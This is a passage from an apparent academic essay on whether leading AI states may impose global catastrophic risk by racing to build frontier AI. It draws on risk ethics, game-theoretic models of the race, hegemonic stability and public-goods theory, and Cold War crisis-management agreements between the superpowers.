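The roles on Bull's list, such as controlling crises and limiting war, mostly give great powers reasons to reduce danger. An AI race could make those roles harder to fulfill. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that a race would make the balance of power harder to judge, so both sides might go to war expecting to win.

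### Shared gains and exchanged risks

Hansson tries to specify when one person may expose another to risk, which makes his work useful for the arguments from benefit and exchange. He rejects the usual standard in risk analysis, which allows a risk whenever total benefits outweigh total expected harm. A polluting Swedish factory could pass that test because the whole country profits, even though the people next door bear all of the health risk and get only a small part of the money.

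Hansson also imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. Sending in the only available repairman would give him a 90 per cent chance of dying. Releasing the gas would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1 per cent chance, for ten expected deaths in total. Sending the repairman would minimise expected deaths, but Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him because doing so would be unfair to him.

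At the other extreme, forbidding every risk that doesn't benefit the person exposed to it would end road traffic, since a woman in Stockholm gains nothing from most strangers' driving. Requiring everyone's actual consent would be no better.

Hansson therefore considers exchanges of risk. People can accept the same risk from each other, as drivers do, or swap different risks, as when you live near a factory whose products I use and I live near one whose products you use. But a society could meet this standard while giving all the dangerous work to a lower class that was only slightly better off than it would be outside society. So his final version adds fairness, requiring that nobody be exposed to a risk unless it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

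By this standard, the argument from benefit has to show that people in Peru gain fairly, not just that the total gain for the world is large. It also has to compare racing with building AI more slowly, not with never building it. If Peru would get the same medicines either way, racing only brings them sooner. That can matter enormously to a woman in Lima whose cancer will kill her in three years, but her neighbours also bear the extra risk from racing.

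The argument from exchange works best between the United States and China, because each exposes the other to roughly the same kind of danger. It works badly for bystanders such as Bolivia, which burns fuel and loses forest but does nothing that exposes Americans to a several per cent chance of global catastrophe. Even if the two powers impose equal risks on each other, both impose far more risk on bystanders than bystanders impose on them.

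Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, doubts that an exchange of risks can justify even driving, because some pedestrians never drive and it is hard to tell whether different risks balance out. He relies more on whether people can control the risks they impose. A careful driver can be fairly sure of not hitting anyone, so a ban on driving would restrict her freedom too much. A risk of serious harm needs a special justification if nobody controls it, or if it looks controllable but could hurt a great many people at once. Frontier AI would therefore need that justification even if its developers were confident that they could control it.

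Steigleder thinks a risky practice can be justified if it protects people from greater risks and no safer practice would do so. Everyone exposed must be better protected overall, and society must act as an insurer for those who are harmed, with the people who gain most paying most. The leading AI companies and their governments would therefore contribute the most to any fund for victims.

Contractualists ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle that permits an action. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek applies this test to risk in *Imposing Risk* (2017). He argues that exposing someone to a risk can wrong her even if no harm follows, because it takes away safe options, much as a hidden trap does. In a review for Jotwell, Kenneth Simons responds with the example of a surgeon who leaves a sponge inside a patient. The sponge could kill the patient at any time, whatever she does,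 so it doesn't make any particular choice less safe, but she plainly has a complaint.

A global AI risk is more like the sponge than the trap, because a farmer in the Andes can't avoid it. Oberdiek therefore seems right that exposing people to risk needs justification in itself, but his explanation of why doesn't fit this case very well.

Oberdiek argues that a contractualist test doesn't give every cautious person a veto. In his example, Amish farmers may have no use for cars but do benefit from living where people can take risks of that general kind, so they couldn't reasonably reject a principle that allowed any activity with a similar risk profile. A defender of AI could say the same about Peru, but the principle would then have to cover every state. If ten states each ran an independent 4 per cent chance of a global catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 34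 per cent. Both Peru and the United States could reasonably reject a principle that allowed this.

Contractualists also disagree about when to weigh people's complaints. Before a risk is taken, each person may face only a small chance of death, which a decent chance of a cure could outweigh. Afterwards, the people who died have a complaint that nobody else's modest gain can match, and if only their complaint counted, we would have to ban flying. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harms that occur and the risks people live under. A leading AI state would then have to justify its actions to possible victims and to everyone living under the threat.

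### The race and the lesser evil

The lesser-evil argument is the closest to what American leaders have said. In July 2025 the US government said in its AI Action Plan that it was "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". By September President Trump was saying that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

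These lines are about American advantage. They would persuade a Peruvian only with the further premise that she would be safer or freer if the United States won. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both offered something like this premise, arguing that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing the technology before authoritarian states do. Both men have since called for a slower pace.

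An example with invented numbers helps show how much the argument can establish. Suppose a global AI catastrophe would kill 10 million people, and "we" are the state that wants to race.

| What happens | Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Only our careless rival builds | 5% | 500,000 |
| We race and stay ahead | 4% | 400,000 |
| Both of us hold back | 1% | 100,000 |

Racing lowers the risk by one percentage point and saves 100,000 expected lives compared with letting a rival race alone. Compared with joint restraint, it raises the risk by three points and adds 300,000 expected deaths. Both comparisons are correct, but the argument for racing relies only on the first. A state that claims to manage international order is not entitled to choose only the baseline that favours racing. If joint restraint, with its 1 per cent risk, might be achievable, the state's role obliges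 it to try for it.

Trying to get both sides to hold back doesn't require us to hold back regardless of what the rival does, because the risk would be 5 per cent if we held back and the rival built anyway. But we don't need to be certain that the rival would follow us. Let *p* be the probability that it holds back if we do. The risk is 1 per cent if both sides hold back, so our holding back carries a risk of 1 × *p* + 5 × (1 − *p*), or 5 − 4*p* per cent. If racing carries a 4 per cent risk regardless of what the rival would otherwise have done, holding back is safer whenever *p* is above one quarter. Diplomacy could raise *p*.

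China may be more likely to hold back than the race argument suggests. Rendall and colleagues judged in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They add that at most one country could win such a race, and that it might not be the United States.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither raced than if both did. A state scores 4 for racing alone, 3 if nobody races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival does. They then lower the score for mutual racing to 1 because of its dangers, and the score for racing alone to 3 because a lead may not bring dominance if rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres.

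On these numbers, racing no longer gains a state anything if its rival holds back, but it still scores 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Racing is therefore never the worse choice. Their stronger argument is that one state's choice affects the other's. A state that races gives its rival a reason to fear domination, and may start the race it claimed only to be joining. They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

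Their scores also leave out bystanders. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which competitors bear the danger equally, and finds that raising the risk of catastrophe doesn't stop them. If the danger to themselves wouldn't stop the competitors, bystanders can't rely on it for protection.

Each rival's licence to race also depends on the other racing, so if either the United States or China stopped, the other would lose its excuse. Each could say that if it slowed down, the worse power would take the lead, and one of them might even be right. But the people they put at risk can still object to the race itself, which the two powers could agree to end.

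Washington and Beijing also can't both be the safer builder. A bystander who hears each make that claim, and has no independent evidence, might give the two claims even odds. Suppose a race carries a 4 per cent risk if the more careful state leads and a 6 per cent risk if the more careless one does. The expected risk is then 5 per cent whichever state leads, which is no better than the outcome that racing was supposed to prevent. If the rival is actually the more careful state, leaving development to it would probably have been safer than racing.

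### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

A defender could point out that nuclear weapons already pose a similar danger to billions of people whose governments don't have them. Bull defended nuclear deterrence as a support of order. In an essay collected by Bell and Thatcher, the historian Robert O'Neill explains that Bull accepted nuclear weapons for deterring war but not for fighting it. Bull thought their frightfulness had made war between nuclear powers irrational, and that making war less frightful would make it more likely. He didn't expect governments to disarm completely, because they wanted to be able to defend themselves.

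This is also a lesser-evil argument, and it has some of the same strengths. A state that unilaterally gave up its arsenal might make war more likely, just as one that unilaterally gave up AI might leave its development to someone worse. In both cases, outsiders bear the danger from a rivalry they aren't part of.

But Bull was defending a stalemate, whereas the race argument is about winning. He opposed missile defences because he thought they would make nuclear war more rational and so more likely, and he wanted both sides to promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Rendall and colleagues report fears that advanced AI could locate a rival's submarines and mobile launchers, or make an impenetrable missile defence. Others think countermeasures would defeat such efforts. If the fears are right, though, Bull's reasons for supporting deterrence are reasons to oppose the race.

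AI is also dangerous in ordinary use. A missile can deter an enemy without leaving its silo, but an AI system has to run to be useful, and while it runs it could escape control even if no one has decided to attack.

The Cold War was more precarious than the comparison suggests. Kempkey and colleagues argue that the great powers avoided war with one another by managing a constantly high risk, and that they sometimes only just succeeded. This depended on direct communication, hours to decide, and an understanding of which nuclear red lines not to cross. AI could disrupt that communication and leave less time to decide.

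Bull also cared about why a state wanted dangerous technology. India described its first nuclear test, in 1974, as a peaceful explosion with economic aims. According to O'Neill, Bull thought this rationale contemptible, although he considered security a respectable reason to want the bomb. He might have had a similarly low opinion of a government that endangered other countries so that its companies could sell more AI.

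Even if the comparison were closer, deterrence wouldn't be a very secure moral precedent. Hoffmann (1987), in *Superpower Ethics*, credited the superpowers' rules, including deterrence, with preserving order, but judged them ethically flawed and ultimately unstable. The absence of nuclear war doesn't refute him. Hansson describes an engineer who lets a heavy load cross a bridge that has a 50 per cent chance of collapsing, and she was wrong to take that chance even if the bridge holds.

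A long period without nuclear war can also be luck. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent each year, an invented figure, the world would still have a 37 per cent chance of getting through a century without one. Rendall and colleagues think the long peace has made people complacent about deterrence, and that early success in controlling AI could do the same.

### What a licence would require

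A state may sometimes be justified in creating a global risk, as rangers may be justified in lighting a fire. But given the objections to the four arguments, a licence to do so would have to meet at least these conditions:

1. The risk is necessary to prevent a greater one. Wanting to be first doesn't count.
2. No safer joint option is available, and the state has made a serious attempt to agree on one with its rivals.
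3. The people exposed get a fair share of the benefits, and compensation if things go wrong.
4. They have a voice, which means that they know about the risk beforehand and can change the terms, though no single government has a veto.
5. The risk stays below a stated limit, and outsiders can check that it does.

The builders should have to prove that they meet these conditions. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) similarly argues that proponents of artificial general intelligence should have to show that its risks are manageable, rather than opponents having to show that they aren't. This seems fair, since the builders have most of the evidence and bystanders can't inspect their laboratories.

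The limit would be difficult to set. Hansson reports that the most common proposals for a negligible risk of death are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. In the invented example, if the 10 million victims were spread evenly over 8.3 billion people, a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe would give each person about a 1 in 21,000 chance of dying. Even under joint restraint, each person would have a 1 in 83,000 chance of dying, slightly above the looser limit of 1 in 100,000.

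A limit on each person's risk isn't enough either, because the deaths would all come at once. Governments can reasonably use averages for road safety, where thousands of separate accidents even out, but Hansson points out that this doesn't happen with a nuclear war. A licence for frontier AI would therefore also need a ceiling on the probability of the catastrophe itself.

A state can't make up for failing one condition by doing well on another. An unnecessary risk doesn't become acceptable because the state shares the profits generously. Even a state that met all five conditions would still owe something to the people it endangered, because on Hansson's view their right not to be put at risk still exists when it is overridden. At a minimum, the state should keep looking for safer methods.

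Being a great power would do little to help a state meet these conditions. Free and informed recognition by other states might be evidence that they had a voice, but it wouldn't show that the risk was necessary or small enough. If Norway met all five conditions, it would be as entitled to create the risk as the United States.

A defender might reply that no government could satisfy all this in an emergency. If a hostile state were three weeks from finishing a system that could disable everyone else's defences, nobody could spend those weeks consulting 191 governments.

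Steigleder has some sympathy for this kind of reply. He thinks a very good chance of saving lives could conceivably justify exposing other people to a smaller risk of serious harm. But he restricts this to particular emergencies and rules out practices that permanently endanger some people to help others. An ambulance may break the speed limit on its way to a dying patient, as long as the driver keeps control, but that doesn't mean we should abolish speed limits. The AI race has gone on for years, so it looks more like a practice than an emergency.

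It also matters who created the emergency. Steigleder compares a surgeon, who may offer a dangerous operation to a patient who would otherwise die, with an employer who offers dangerous work to someone who would otherwise be unemployed. The surgeon didn't cause the patient's lack of options, but the employer could make the work safer and chooses not to. A state that raced for years, refused to negotiate and then found itself in an emergency would be more like the employer.

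In a genuine emergency, some of the conditions could be relaxed. Governments could agree beforehand on who may act and within what limits, as cities do with ambulances, and the acting state could disclose everything and compensate people afterwards. The necessity condition would have to stay, because without necessity there is no emergency. The limit on risk shouldn't be relaxed much either. With catastrophic risks, Steigleder would generally accept too much precaution rather than too little, unless the precaution itself carries a catastrophic risk. Rushing out an untested system to beat a rival's would be a precaution of that kind.

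## AI safety as a public good supplied by a leading state

A leading AI state creates risks, but it may also pay for research and testing that make AI safer for everyone, including people whose governments contribute nothing. A defender of AI privileges could argue that this service earns the state some latitude. Other states do seem to expect such services. Ben Zala, in the forum *Contemporary Great Power Relations*, suspects that smaller states once asked the great powers mainly to keep their quarrels from turning into war, but now also expect public goods from them.

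A public good is a benefit that people enjoy whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. A lower chance of AI catastrophe fits this definition well, since Bolivians would be safer even if Bolivia had spent nothing to bring it about.

### Kindleberger's stabilizer

The economist Charles Kindleberger gave the best-known argument that public goods need a leading state. In *The World in Depression* (1973), he blamed the length and depth of the 1930s slump on a lack of leadership. Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy, and the United States could have done so but wasn't willing.

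Kindleberger thought a leading state had to do three things: keep its market fairly open to imports, lend more abroad during slumps, and supply emergency money in a crisis (Cohen 2008, *A Really Big Question*). These are expensive, and other countries benefit from them without paying. As Webb and Krasner (1989) explain in *Hegemonic stability theory*, a world of small and medium-sized countries would therefore produce too little stability, because each would hope that another would provide it. Kindleberger concluded that the world economy needs "one stabilizer", which must carry more than its fair share of the burden.

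The political scientists Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner turned this into a broader theory in which the leader acts for its own benefit. Robert Keohane, who disagreed with it, named it *hegemonic stability theory* in 1980. In this theory, a hegemon is any state strong enough to set and uphold rules for others, with or without their consent, a wider meaning than Bull's.

### When one state will pay for everyone

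A self-interested state will supply a public good alone if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost. Suppose that protecting the world from some AI danger costs $30 billion and is worth $100 billion to the world. If the leading state receives $40 billion of that benefit, it gains $10 billion by paying the entire cost, so it will pay even if nobody helps. Everyone else receives the remaining $60 billion of benefit without contributing.

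If the leader captures only 20, it would lose 10 by paying alone, so it won't pay, even though the world would gain 70. Only the leader's share of the benefit has changed. This is why American decline worried people in the 1970s. According to Cohen, the United States produced a third of the world's output in 1950 and less than a quarter by 1975, although the decline then levelled off.

### Snidal's objections

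The political scientist Duncan Snidal argued in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (1985) that the theory covers only a special case, because it has to assume both that the issue involves a public good and that states can't act collectively to supply it. The second assumption often fails. Suppose the leader captures 20 of the 100 in benefits and a second state captures 15. Neither would pay the full 30 alone, but if the leader pays 17 and the other pays 13, they gain 3 and 2. Each can make its payment depend on the other's, and in a group this small, each would notice if the other stopped paying.

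Snidal also showed that a hegemon's decline could leave the world better off. Suppose the leader could spend another 30 to extend the protection, adding 60 to the world's benefit. A leader with a 40 per cent share would gain only 24 from the extension, so it would stop at the basic version. Now suppose the leader's share falls to 30 per cent while a second state's rises to 30 per cent. Together they would gain 60 from the basic version and 36 from the extension, so both are worth paying for. The two states split the cost, and the world's benefit rises from 100 to 160.

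This depends on the two states cooperating, which the United States and China may not do. Gowa, in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, replied that critics of hegemonic stability theory overstate their case. But the historical record gives the theory only limited support. Cohen reports that Krasner's own study of trade fitted the theory in only three of the six periods he examined, and that Barry Eichengreen found evidence for and against it in monetary systems.

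Snidal also points out that a hegemon can force other states to pay. A leader that captures 20 could demand 15 from the others and pay the remaining 15 itself. It would gain 5 and they would gain 65. But a state strong enough to collect 15 might be able to collect 75, in which case it would gain 65 and they would gain 5. The world gets the same protection and the same total gain of 70 in both cases, so we can't tell whether an arrangement is fair just from the fact that a hegemon supplies a public good. If Washington made safety testing available only to governments that bought American chips, for example, we would need to know the price of the chips to judge whether the arrangement was fair.

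### Best efforts and weakest links

So far we have assumed that the cost buys a fixed amount of protection, no matter who pays. But public goods differ in how individual efforts combine. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) distinguished goods that depend on the sum of everyone's efforts from *best-shot* goods, which depend only on the largest effort, and *weakest-link* goods, which depend only on the smallest.

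Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot good, because one successful mission saves everybody. A sea wall is a weakest-link good if each family on an island builds its own stretch, because the water will come in at the lowest point. Smallpox eradication was also a weakest-link good. Most countries had been free of the disease for years when the last natural case appeared in Somalia in 1977, but until then they had to guard against imported cases.

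Suppose three countries make efforts of 9, 5 and 1. The largest effort sets the level of a best-shot good, at 9, and the smallest sets the level of a weakest-link good, at 1. If the strongest country raises its effort to 12, the best-shot good rises to 12 but the weakest-link good stays at 1. A leading state can therefore do a great deal for best-shot goods by itself, but very little for weakest-link goods unless it helps or pressures the countries that are behind.

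Hirshleifer found that voluntary effort falls furthest short for best-shot goods, because everyone can wait for someone else to make the effort, whereas a family that neglects its stretch of wall floods its own house. Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* argues that a single country would willingly pay for asteroid defence. This is consistent with Hirshleifer's finding, because an asteroid that would kill everyone is an extreme version of the case in which the leader captures 40. Most safety research offers any one country much less than asteroid defence does.

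Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, apply these categories to AI safety. They treat breakthroughs in making systems robust as best-shot goods and basic monitoring wherever people develop or use AI as a weakest-link good. Extending their approach gives roughly this division:

| Safety work | What decides how well it protects people | What a leading state can do alone |
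|---|---|---|
| Alignment research, on making systems pursue the aims people intend | The best method anyone publishes | A lot |
| Evaluation methods, which test for dangerous abilities | The best test anyone publishes | A lot, though someone must run the test on each model |
| Containment of systems during training and testing | The developer with the worst containment | Secure its own laboratories |
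| Protection of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model | The developer of a comparable model with the worst security | Secure its own laboratories |

Discovering safety methods may be a best-shot good, but adopting them is closer to a weakest-link good, because an alignment method protects nobody from a company that refuses to use it. Sharing safety research can also be dangerous. Blomquist and colleagues point out that better tools for seeing how a model works may help people build a more powerful one as well as oversee it. They think developers can fairly easily separate things like incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms from capability research, but that much of alignment research is harder to separate. A leading state therefore has a reason to keep some of its most valuable safety discoveries from its rivals, even though they may need them most.

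Weakest-link goods raise a different problem for a state seeking credit. Any country could be the weakest link in the fight against smallpox. But only countries with very capable AI models can be the weakest link in containing those models or securing their weights, which mostly means the United States and China. Peru has no frontier laboratory to secure. When the United States improves containment at OpenAI, it protects Peruvians, but mainly from an American company. It is fulfilling the ordinary duty not to endanger people, which doesn't usually earn a state privileges.

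### What governments supplied in 2025 and 2026

Britain has probably been the most useful government supplier of evaluations, though it isn't a leading AI state. It set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with more emphasis on crime and national security and less on matters like bias. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release. Safety groups abroad use its testing tools, and ten other countries have created similar bodies, often with British help.

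The institute also shares knowledge through the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whose secretariat included its staff and staff from Mila, a Canadian research institute. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that in October the institute published technical guidance on gaps in how developers test models during training. The British government promised the institute another £120 million that month, according to *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (Hürriyet Daily News).

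Snidal would have expected a second-rank state to be able to do this, but Britain supplies the service only because developers, most of them American, choose to give it access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. The American government is much better placed to compel them.

The American record is more mixed. The United States helped found an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, and the World Internet Conference credits it with promoting joint tests of frontier models. But American policy has changed with each administration. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts that a 2023 order required companies building powerful AI to share safety details with the government, and that this oversight disappeared after the change of president. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute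 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and also assigned it to resist foreign regulation that the government considered burdensome to American technology.

The center has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found in September that the framework had not been published.

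Other governments can't use a secret evaluation method. Secret testing could still protect foreigners if it led a company to fix a model before releasing it, and publishing every weakness would help attackers. But bystander states can't tell how much protection they are getting, so they have little reason to credit the United States for it. Some American work is more open. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a federal programme, announced in July, that will grade models in selected areas using exclusive data, presumably so that developers can't train their models on the answers.

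China has supplied mostly documents and proposals. The World Internet Conference, which is based in China, cites two versions of a national AI safety framework, the second from September 2025, and the plan for a World AI Cooperation Organization. Other countries can copy a framework for free, but they can't learn from it whether a particular Chinese model is dangerous.

Neither leading AI state has replaced the companies' own testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rely entirely on tests by the companies or by outside testers they select. "Entirely" is slightly too strong given the British tests, but those also depend on the companies' permission.

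### Open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Chinese companies make the strongest of these *open-weight* models, and the American government has encouraged its own companies to publish more. An open-weight model is nearly a perfect public good. A clinic in Kenya can use one without paying the developer, neither Washington nor Beijing can cut off its access, and its use doesn't stop a clinic in Peru from using the same model. Safety researchers can also study the model's internals, which developers of closed models rarely allow.

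Criminals get the same benefits from open-weight models as other users. They can remove the safeguards and keep their copy for as long as they like. The UK's AI Security Institute tested two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If a closed model released in January can find flaws in hospital software, then on these figures anyone will be able to download a model with a similar ability between May and August, and hospitals have until then to repair the flaws.

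A useful open model is a best-shot good, because one is enough for everybody. Keeping a dangerous ability out of circulation is a weakest-link good, because if four developers hold back and a fifth publishes, the four have only delayed its spread. The United States therefore could not supply this protection alone, even if every American company agreed to hold back.

Whether releasing a model is a gift depends on the model. Releasing a good translation model almost certainly is, and releasing one that could guide a novice through making a pathogen almost certainly isn't. For the many models in between, a clinic that benefits from the model and a hospital that is attacked with it may be in different countries, so the clinic can't accept the risk on the hospital's behalf.

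### The danger and the remedy from the same firm

Suppose a company's solvent leaks into a town's wells, and the company also makes the only filter that removes it. The town should probably buy the filters, but buying them doesn't give the company permission to keep leaking. Even if the company gave them away, it would undo only part of the harm.

The same arithmetic applies to a leading AI state. In the earlier example, a leader that captured 40 gave other countries protection worth 60. If the leader's own AI industry had first exposed them to expected harm of 80, they would be 20 worse off than with neither the risk nor the protection. The protection looks like a net benefit only if we measure from a point after the risk was created.

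AI companies are already in a similar position. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British biosecurity laboratory. Both companies sell general-purpose models that could help someone plan a biological attack. The laboratory might still be an excellent idea, and it could also help against natural epidemics.

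In 1985 the sociologist Charles Tilly compared governments with protection rackets. In his account, a racketeer produces a danger and then charges for a shield against it, while a legitimate protector supplies a shield against a danger he barely controls. The United States is somewhere in between, because it could restrain its own laboratories but can't do much about an open-weight model that a Chinese company has already published. Its work against the danger from such models is a real service to other countries, and they might owe it something in return.

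Other countries might owe the leading state only a limited amount for the safety it supplies, though. Robert Nozick imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns to entertain the street, and he denied that you must give up a day to run it just because you had enjoyed listening. People can't easily refuse a public good, so receiving it isn't the same as agreeing to pay. Even if Nozick was wrong and beneficiaries do owe a fair share of the cost, they wouldn't also have to accept some further danger from the supplier. Suppose the leader spends 30 to produce a benefit of 100 and captures 40 of it. The other countries receive 60 per cent of the benefit, so they might owe 18, but the leader gains 10 even if they contribute nothing.

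Blomquist and colleagues warn that calling AI safety a global public good may dilute the accountability of leading developers and states by suggesting that everybody should contribute. Young's social connection model has the same drawback.

A defender's best reply is that making AI safe sometimes requires building dangerous AI. Researchers may need very capable models to learn how to control such models, much as vaccine researchers may need a live virus. This argument could justify building some dangerous systems, but only those the research needs, and only under conditions suited to research. It wouldn't justify selling them to millions of customers or building them sooner to beat a rival.

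Smallpox offers a precedent for this narrower permission. After smallpox was eradicated, the United States and Russia kept the only authorised stocks of the virus, in one laboratory each, partly for work on vaccines and treatments. The World Health Organization reviews proposed research and inspects both sites, and its member states have repeatedly debated when to destroy the stocks. A leading AI state that relied on this precedent would have to let foreign inspectors into its companies' laboratories and ask for approval before experiments began.

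## Restraint and crisis management between rival superpowers

The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to eradicate smallpox while each kept thousands of nuclear warheads aimed at the other. They also signed agreements meant to stop a quarrel or an accident from becoming a war. A defender of AI privileges could cite these agreements as great-power responsibility at its best, and argue that the United States and China are starting to do the same for AI.

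### Who has a claim to restraint

Avoiding and controlling crises is the second of Bull's six roles, and it follows fairly directly from what he meant by order. A war between great powers could destroy the limits on violence, the independence of small states and perhaps the state system itself. Only the great powers can reliably prevent such a war, because a small state like Denmark can't stop Washington and Moscow from fighting, however well it behaves.

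Each superpower owes a duty of restraint and crisis management partly to its rival, whose people would be among the first to die in a nuclear war. It also owes this duty to everyone else who would suffer, because fallout would drift over neutral countries and the loss of trade and harvests would reach even further. The rivals can release each other from their mutual promises, but not from what they owe to outsiders. If Washington and Moscow had both agreed to disconnect their hotline, neither could have accused the other of cheating, but third countries such as Denmark would still have had grounds for complaint.

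### What the Cold War agreements required

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between the American and Soviet governments took hours to arrive. Lawfare quotes the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalling that his embassy gave its telegrams to a messenger and prayed he wouldn't stop to chat with a girl on the way. The hotline agreement of June 1963 set up a direct teletype link. Each government had to keep its end working and get messages to its leader promptly, though neither had to send any.

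A hotline can correct a misunderstanding, but it does much less when both sides understand each other and disagree. The hotline proved useful in the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, after Israel attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were going to help the crew, not to join the war. Leaders also used the hotline over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but Soviet troops stayed for nine years.

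The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 went further by requiring the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could still test underground if the radioactive debris stayed inside their own borders. In 1954 fallout from an American test had sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died, so the treaty limited a risk that bystanders were already bearing. It greatly reduced fallout, although France and China refused to join and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The superpowers moved their tests underground and continued the arms race.

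In the 1971 accident measures agreement, each superpower promised to guard against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. Each also had to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. Each had to give advance notice of missile tests that would extend beyond its territory towards the other.

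Each government judged for itself whether an event was serious enough to report. In November 1979, a training program made American screens show a huge Soviet missile attack. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter about the danger after the press reported the false alarm. In 1983, Soviet satellites falsely detected American missiles, and the public learned of it only years later. Both alarms arguably fell under the agreement, but there is little sign that either government promptly used it to warn the other.

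American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding before the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in May 1972. It required commanders to keep their distance, use agreed signals, avoid simulated attacks, and give a few days' notice of exercises that could endanger shipping. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common, though in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. The agreement probably worked because it covered specific conduct and because admirals on both sides wanted to avoid losing ships.

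One day later the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which let each side defend only two sites with no more than 100 interceptors at each. The limit was later reduced to one site. Like Bull, the treaty's supporters thought missile defences made nuclear war more likely. Each side monitored the other by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide what those satellites were looking for. A joint commission handled disputes. In 1983 the United States spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty didn't allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew after giving the required six months' notice.

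The 1973 agreement on preventing nuclear war was the most ambitious and least precise of the superpowers' crisis-management agreements. The two governments promised to avoid confrontations and to consult urgently whenever a risk of nuclear conflict appeared, even one involving other countries. Less than four months later, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Moscow had learned of the plan a few days earlier and hadn't warned Washington. When Brezhnev threatened to send troops, the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide. The superpowers avoided war, but it's hard to give the agreement much credit for that. The Incidents at Sea agreement achieved more with much narrower commitments.

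### The fear of joint rule

Other states had mixed feelings about this cooperation. After the 1973 agreement, some European members of NATO worried that Washington had weakened its promise to defend them with nuclear weapons. China accused the superpowers of colluding as well as competing. During the Middle East crisis, the French foreign minister, Michel Jobert, complained that the two countries were running the world as a condominium and treating Europe as a "non-person".

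In the forum *Contemporary Great Power Relations*, Ben Zala calls crisis management between the great powers the "minimalist" version of their role and leadership on wider problems the "maximalist" one. He warns that great powers can sacrifice smaller states under the minimalist version. Russia, Prussia and Austria kept the peace with one another in the eighteenth century partly by dividing up Poland, and Zala asks whether the United States and China might one day treat Southeast Asian claims in the South China Sea similarly. Another contributor thinks China would prefer to manage affairs with the United States alone, without Japan.

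This objection applies to some agreements much better than others. Washington and Beijing can set up a hotline without asking anyone else, because it only settles how they talk to each other and takes nothing from a country like Denmark. But they can't bargain away other countries' claims. A deal in which each agreed not to complain when the other's AI agents damaged computers in third countries would take a great deal from a country like Australia.

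### American and Chinese talks on AI

American and Chinese officials first met for formal talks on AI in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The affirmation was an achievement, even though hardly anyone would argue for the opposite, because Beijing often suspects that American proposals for reducing risk are meant to hold China back.

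The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. If a president ordered a nuclear strike because an AI system had mistaken a flock of birds for missiles, a human would still have controlled the decision, but the result would be just as bad as if the AI had ordered the strike. The leaders also did not set up a way to check whether either side was complying.

The official talks then lapsed. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, argued in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that it would be "deeply irresponsible" for China and the United States to race ahead without discussing the risks. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two countries went more than two years without an official AI dialogue. Xi and President Trump agreed to start one when they met in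 Beijing in May 2026.

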